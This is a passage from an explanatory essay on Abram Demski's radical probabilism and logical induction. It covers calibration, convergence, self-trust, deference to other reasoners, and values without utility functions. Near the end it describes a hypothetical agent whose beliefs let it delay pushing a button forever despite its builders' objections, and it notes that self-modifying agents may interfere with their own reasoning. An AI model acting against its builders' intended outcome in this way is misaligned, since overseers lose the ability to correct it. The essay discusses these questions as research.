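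A more general objection, which Demski accepts, is that any change of belief can be described as Bayesian. If we divide the possibilities finely enough, some set of likelihoods will turn the old probabilities into the new ones, whatever they are, provided that no probability rises from zero. But we can find those likelihoods only after working out the new probabilities, so Bayes' rule doesn't help us calculate the new probabilities. In logical induction, for example, more than one set of prices may balance the traders' orders on a given day. Once the algorithm has chosen one, we can describe the change as an update on virtual evidence, but the market had no earlier probability for that evidence from which to calculate the new prices.

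### Beliefs must settle down

Demski finds stronger limits by looking at long series of changes. One is that a reasoner may not change its mind back and forth forever, which a Bayesian can do. Suppose a Bayesian is sure that a coin lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time and gives each hypothesis 50%, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds on the 2/3 hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the Bayesian is more than 99.9% sure of that hypothesis whenever heads are ten ahead, and equally sure of the other whenever tails are ten ahead. If the tosses continue forever, both will happen infinitely often, and the Bayesian will keep switching from near certainty in one hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

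Her predictions would be better if she stayed at 50% on each hypothesis, since she would then give heads a 50% chance every time. But under Bayes' rule the millionth toss moves the odds as much as the first. Her odds therefore never settle, and a bookie can profit from her by buying low and selling high.

An ordinary Dutch book guarantees the bookie a profit, but here the bookie could be left with a losing bet if her beliefs settled. Traders in logical induction may take that risk as long as their possible losses are bounded. When a reader raised the problem, Demski agreed that his proof doesn't work for versions of radical probabilism that require a guaranteed profit. He pointed to a different proof by Sandy Zabell, which he said he had not studied in detail.

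A Bayesian can reply that the prior is at fault because it gave no probability to a fair coin, and that adding this hypothesis would solve the problem. This reply assumes realizability, which means that the true state of the world is among the hypotheses the reasoner considers possible. Demski answers that no reasoner can satisfy this assumption in general, because the world is bigger than anything that fits inside a reasoner. Even ideal reasoners can't all predict one another perfectly. If two of them play rock-paper-scissors, each will try to make a move the other does not expect.

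A better Bayesian reply is that the hypotheses need not include the whole truth, because the reasoner will settle on the best one available if there is one. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, in effect covers every possible bias of a coin. After h heads in n tosses, it gives the next toss a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads, and its predictions approach the bias of any ordinary coin. But suppose a coin gives 5 heads, then 25 tails, then 125 heads, with each run five times as long as the last. No fixed bias fits this sequence best, and Laplace's prediction swings between about 5/6 and 1/6 forever.

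We could add hypotheses about runs, and a critic could then find another sequence that defeats them. Demski isn't sure whether the critic could always do this. His trolling argument shows that ordinary Bayesian updating with a computable prior can't guarantee convergence when the evidence includes logical combinations of statements, but he notes that the theorem has many caveats. He suspects that any prior that avoids this problem is either uncomputable or "really dumb".

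### Eight out of ten

Demski also requires calibration. Among the events to which a reasoner gives 80%, about eight in ten should happen. If nine in ten happen, a trader can buy shares in them at 80 cents and receive $1 for nine out of every ten, for an average profit of 10 cents a share. Any particular batch of shares could still lose money, so this is not a sure gain. It counts against a logical inductor all the same, just as underpricing the digits of pi does. Demski does not know whether other formal versions of Jeffrey's view also require calibration. (One such version is in Skyrms (2006), *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*.)

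A reasoner that notices its 80% predictions come true more than 80% of the time can raise them without a theory of why they were too low. Bayes' rule contains no such step. A Bayesian could treat her own past predictions as evidence, but she would need hypotheses about herself as a part of the world. Demski finds it odd that so many people who recommend Bayes' rule also keep calibration charts, when the rule does not by itself make anyone calibrated.

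Even good reasoners can look badly calibrated for long periods. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a list of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own very late digit of pi, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. Someone who can't calculate the digits should give each sentence 50%. But if a block of a billion sentences turns out to be true, nearly all the sentences she has rated at 50% so far will have been true, and after a later, larger block, most may have been false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove calibration only under extra conditions, for example that the proportion of true sentences settles towards a fixed value.

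It is an open question whether Solomonoff's method of induction converges or is calibrated when none of the programs it considers is the right one. The usual way to prove that the method has a good property is to find a program in its mixture that already has it, and Demski sees no way to do that for convergence or calibration. To prove that a logical inductor has a property, it is enough to describe a trader that would profit if the property failed. Demski grants that, even without the right program, Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence of observations almost as well as any computable method. The Bayesian may therefore lose little if all that matters is the score for predicting the next observation.

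### Advice without a formula

One reader, who used Bayes' rule at work, complained that Demski had taken away a practical rule and offered nothing to replace it. Demski replied that logical induction does specify how to update, but he did not yet know how to present it as a practical method. He had already said at the start of *Radical Probabilism* that his project, if successful, should have produced new tools, such as a revised information theory and some counterpart to Bayesian networks, and that he had none to offer. He also argues in his defence that Bayesians do not explain where updates come from either. They take observations as given, and the designer of an AI system has to decide what counts as one.

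Demski's practical advice is to keep doing Bayesian reasoning but notice where it fails to describe how people change their minds. For example, someone can lose confidence in a model because its predictions keep failing, even if she has no alternative yet. Bayes' rule doesn't allow this, since one hypothesis can lose probability only if others gain it.

Demski also advises against departing from Bayes' rule in a predictable direction. If the woman with the forecast gives rain an 80% chance conditional on a wet forecast, the beliefs she might hold after seeing one should average 80%, even if she can't predict which one she will hold. He doesn't prove this principle, and warns that it probably needs further conditions.

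## Can a reasoner trust its own future beliefs?

Jeffrey and Demski allow a single fluid update to move a belief almost anywhere, so it isn't obvious why a reasoner should give next week's beliefs more weight than this week's. A Bayesian can give her future beliefs more weight because she expects to change her mind only when she learns something. Demski argues that a reasoner can have much the same confidence in its future beliefs without Bayes' rule.

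### Today's price and tomorrow's

He starts from conservation of expected evidence. This principle says that today's probability for a statement should equal the average of the probabilities one might give it later, weighted by how likely each now seems:

P_n(X) = E_n[P_m(X)]

Here m is a later day than n, and E_n is the average according to day n's beliefs. Bayesians derive the principle from the laws of conditional probability. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski derives it from a bet, without assuming anything about what causes beliefs to change.

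Suppose an agent gives X a probability of 0.70 today but expects its probability next week to average 0.60, because it thinks 0.90 and 0.30 are equally likely. Today a bookie charges the agent 70 cents for a share that pays $1 if X is true. He also pays the agent 60 cents for a certificate that will pay him next week's probability in dollars, so 90 cents if that probability is 0.90. Next week he collects on the certificate and buys the share back at the agent's new price.

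| The agent's cash, in cents | If it moves to 0.90 | If it moves to 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the share | −70 | −70 |
| Sells the certificate | +60 | +60 |
| Pays out on the certificate | −90 | −30 |
| Sells the share back | +90 | +30 |
| Total | −10 | −10 |

Whatever probability the agent ends up with, the last two trades cancel, so it loses 10 cents for certain. If the agent instead expected its probability to rise, the bookie would reverse every trade.

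This bookie needs to know only the agent's present average of its possible later beliefs, while the bookie in Lewis's argument must know how the agent will respond to a particular observation. But the agent must have beliefs about its own later beliefs, and a commenter on one of Demski's posts called the argument fragile for this reason. Demski replied that logical induction already shows how a reasoner can model itself. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of the principle for any series of sentences that a polynomial-time program can list. They show that the gap between the nth sentence's price on day n and the market's expectation that day of its price on a chosen later day shrinks to zero as n grows.

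### Deferring to a later self

An agent can satisfy this principle and still have no reason to trust itself. Imagine one that is at 50% on X and expects to move tomorrow to 90% or 10%, depending on the toss of a coin that has nothing to do with X. Its later beliefs average 50%, but they contain no information. To exclude such cases, Demski states a stronger condition, strong self-trust:

P_n(X | P_m(X) = y) = y

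If the agent learned today that it would give X a probability of y on day m, it would give X that probability now. The coin-tosser fails this test, since it would stay at 50% even if it knew it would move to 90%. A bookie can profit from this. Today he agrees to buy X from the agent at 50 cents if the agent moves to 90%, and to sell X to the agent at 50 cents if the agent moves to 10%. Tomorrow only one deal will take effect, and he can close it at the agent's new price for a gain of 40 cents.

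Van Fraassen proposed the same formula in 1984 as the principle of Reflection. According to *Superconditioning* (2024), the principle's main point is that it also applies when nobody can name a proposition that the agent has learned, which is the kind of change Jeffrey had in mind. Skyrms proved that it holds in his version of Jeffrey's view whenever the agent gives y a positive probability. But *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* mentions the principle while explaining that arguments about rationality based on bets made at different times are so controversial because they seem to support too much.

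### A sentence about its own price

Demski warns that strong self-trust is a bit too strong. The problem arises with a sentence S that means "the price of S on day m is below 1/2", a kind of sentence logicians have known how to construct since Gödel. If a reasoner learns that the price will be 0.4, it can infer that S is true, so its probability for S should be 1, not 0.4. If it learns that the price will be 0.5, it can infer that S is false, so the probability should be 0. No possible price satisfies the formula, so a reasoner that obeyed it would have to ignore something it could prove in one line.

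Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate what happens instead with a friend who owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at 10 tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become nearly certain that you will, your confidence should drop, because high confidence would make the claim false. If you become fairly sure that you won't, your confidence should rise sharply. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show your probability above or below it.

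A logical inductor's prices also tend to 1/2 on a series of sentences like S, each about its own price on a different day, and no efficient trader can find a pattern that separates the true sentences from the false ones. Once a sentence's day has passed, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the exact price and determine whether the sentence is true.

The form of self-trust that logical inductors do satisfy is roughly this:

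P_now(X | P_later(X) > p) ≳ p

For example, if the market assumes that its later price for X will be above 95%, it now gives X a probability of at least about 95%, even if it otherwise considers X unlikely. Like the paper's other guarantees, this holds in the limit. The theorem also blurs the condition "above p", so that a later price only just above p counts partially. This blurring keeps S from being a counterexample. Given that the later price of S will be exactly 1/2, the market gives S a probability near 0. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 1/2, it gives S a probability of about 1/2, because it can't predict which side of 1/2 the price will fall on. The market can therefore defer to its later self on ordinary questions and still expect to do better than its later self on paradoxes.

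The result is useful because the market trusts prices it hasn't yet calculated. Demski points out in *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 call for research partners, that it is easy to trust someone whose every action you can predict. Earlier MIRI work on trust gave agents an imaginary device that showed them the result of any computation in advance, including their own.

### The pill and the cosmic ray

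Still, a reasoner need not accept whatever it happens to believe next. Demski imagines someone who could either think hard about a question until tomorrow or take a psychedelic pill that rewrites her beliefs at random. She has reason to defer to tomorrow's beliefs only if they come from thinking. On his reading, a radical probabilist trusts the continuation of a good process of thinking and treats the pill as an interruption of it.

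When a reader asked how this follows from the axioms, Demski conceded that it doesn't. He called it the sensible interpretation of them and said it needed a lot more development. Logical induction makes part of the distinction precise. Its theorem is about the market's mathematically defined prices, so it doesn't imply that the market should trust what the computer prints tomorrow if a cosmic ray corrupts it tonight.

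But a reasoner also has to know which physical process will produce the prices it trusts. A commenter pointed out that a logical inductor can come to trust the program it is running, but only as one program among many, because it cannot know that this program is itself. Demski agreed that this is a real philosophical problem and set it aside for the time being.

People are in a worse position because, Demski writes, we expect to reach better conclusions by doing philosophy but have no clean description of what counts as continuing our own thinking. Books and conversations change our minds from outside, as pills do, and the axioms give no way to tell good influences from bad ones.

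### Trusting another reasoner

The same formula can describe trust between two reasoners if we replace the later self's probability with the other reasoner's. Demski disagreed with a reader who assumed that a logical inductor would trust any process that meets the logical induction criterion. He said that two inductors may never come to trust each other on undecidable sentences, even if one has had far longer to think.

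"Logical Induction" proves that each market's price for an undecidable sentence settles strictly between 0 and 1, but its criterion doesn't determine where. Suppose one market settles at 0.2 and the other at 0.7. A trader in the first market might buy shares because the second prices them higher, but the deductive process never proves or disproves the sentence, so the bet never pays out. The first market therefore has no way to learn that the second is a better guide. A reasoner also cannot safely switch from one rational process to another halfway through, since the first may have no reason to accept the second's conclusions.

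Demski thinks two inductors will eventually trust each other on empirical questions, where both get enough feedback. He bases this on an unpublished theorem, so readers can't check its assumptions or how much feedback it requires.

This problem is now his main research topic. He has called an agent's trust in itself the ["simpler (already difficult) case"]. The *Abram Demski* page of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has a version with two inductors. One represents human progress in science and philosophy, the other represents the progress of AI, and he asks when one should trust the other.

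### Endorsing one's own method

A reasoner might trust its future beliefs and still wish it reasoned by other rules. In *Reflective Bayesianism* (2021), Demski distinguishes using a method from endorsing it. For example, mathematicians who work in set theory believe its axioms are consistent, although the axioms can't prove this unless they are inconsistent. A reasoner is reflectively consistent if it endorses the method it uses.

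Demski argues that a Bayesian can fail this test because she may prefer beliefs she can't write out. Demski accepts that, judged by her own prior, no other prior she can write out in full will predict better. But suppose a task depends on factoring large numbers. She doesn't know the factors, but she can see that a program that calculates them would produce better probabilities than hers, and she can choose to adopt its results. She would then change her beliefs without any new observation of the world.

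To rule out such changes, she needs assumptions that Bayes' rule doesn't supply. She could assume that nobody learns anything just by thinking, but Demski sees no way to justify this for anyone without unlimited computing power. Or she could assume that one of her hypotheses is the best available, but the Bayesian who oscillates between two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin can't.

She might instead assume that her probabilities are calibrated, or that she can easily calibrate them by checking her record. Demski finds this fairly plausible, but adds that calibration is computationally hard in general. He claims only that these views influenced how people thought, not that Bayesians consciously hold any of them.

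Demski says that an agent able to rewrite itself might prefer a successor that thinks for longer and arrives at a different policy. So it is a mistake to argue that an agent that always picks the best policy by its own prior will never want to change its rules, on the grounds that every alternative looks at best equally good. In *Seeking Collaborators* he therefore calls self-trust the bottleneck, since an agent that trusts its later reasoning has less reason to interfere with it. Eisenstat has proved a limited self-trust result for agents that make decisions using logical induction.

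### What could the reasoner have known?

A commenter on *Reflective Bayesianism* questioned the standard behind all of this. To disregard bookies who know too much, we must first decide what the agent could have known, which is much of what we wanted a theory of knowledge to tell us. Logical induction sets the limit at polynomial time. The commenter suspected that we find this limit reasonable only because we have an algorithm that meets it, in which case we could drop the bookies and ask what a reasoner can realistically work out.

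Demski replied that the criterion came first and the algorithm followed soon after. Without the criterion, he said, the algorithm's good properties would be a disorganised list with no explanation of why they occur together. He accepted that Dutch books are not the only possible foundation, and said he believed philosophers now prefer arguments based on the desire to be correct. His reply is a good defence of the criterion as a way of finding results, but it does not show that polynomial time is the right measure of what a reasoner could have known. He also accepts that simpler versions of Jeffrey's view just assume an answer.

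### Values without a utility function

Demski extends the argument to values. In one thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to commit murder. Demski agrees that agents will usually resist arbitrary changes to their values, but he thinks they can welcome others, such as those produced by a reasoning process they trust.

On a common view, an agent's values are a utility function, a computable function that assigns a number to every complete way the world could be. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski argues that an agent needs only an expected value for each event it can think about and a coherent way of revising these values. He takes the idea from a framework that Jeffrey developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker.

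His example is a button that is worth 10 points if the agent ever pushes it and −10 if it never does. No program can calculate this score from a complete record of the agent's days, because after any number of days without a push, the push might still come tomorrow. The agent can still have an expected score. Suppose it starts by giving probability 1/2 to never pushing, 1/4 to pushing on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on, so its expected score is 0. After one day without a push, the probability of never pushing rises to 2/3 and the expected score falls to about −3.3. After two days, the probability is 4/5 and the expected score is −6. Demski notes that an agent like this would push the button immediately.

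A reviewer replied that expectations can be uncomputable too. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent pushes the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate what happens on a given day, but no program can calculate the probability that the agent ever pushes the button. The reviewer also doubted that we need uncomputable values. Demski later said that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration, combining the point about computability with the separate points that beliefs and values can each be about events instead of whole worlds.

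Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, in which the total score is uncertain and the market's prices give it an expected value each day. These values are always computable and obey a form of conservation of expected evidence, but they may be far from the truth. If delay brings some real benefit, the agent could put off pushing the button forever while still believing that it will probably push it one day. Demski considers this belief coherent, because logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about whether a process ever stops. He also accepts that the people who built such an agent might strongly object, and in 2020 he left open how they could give it feedback that would prevent the mistake.
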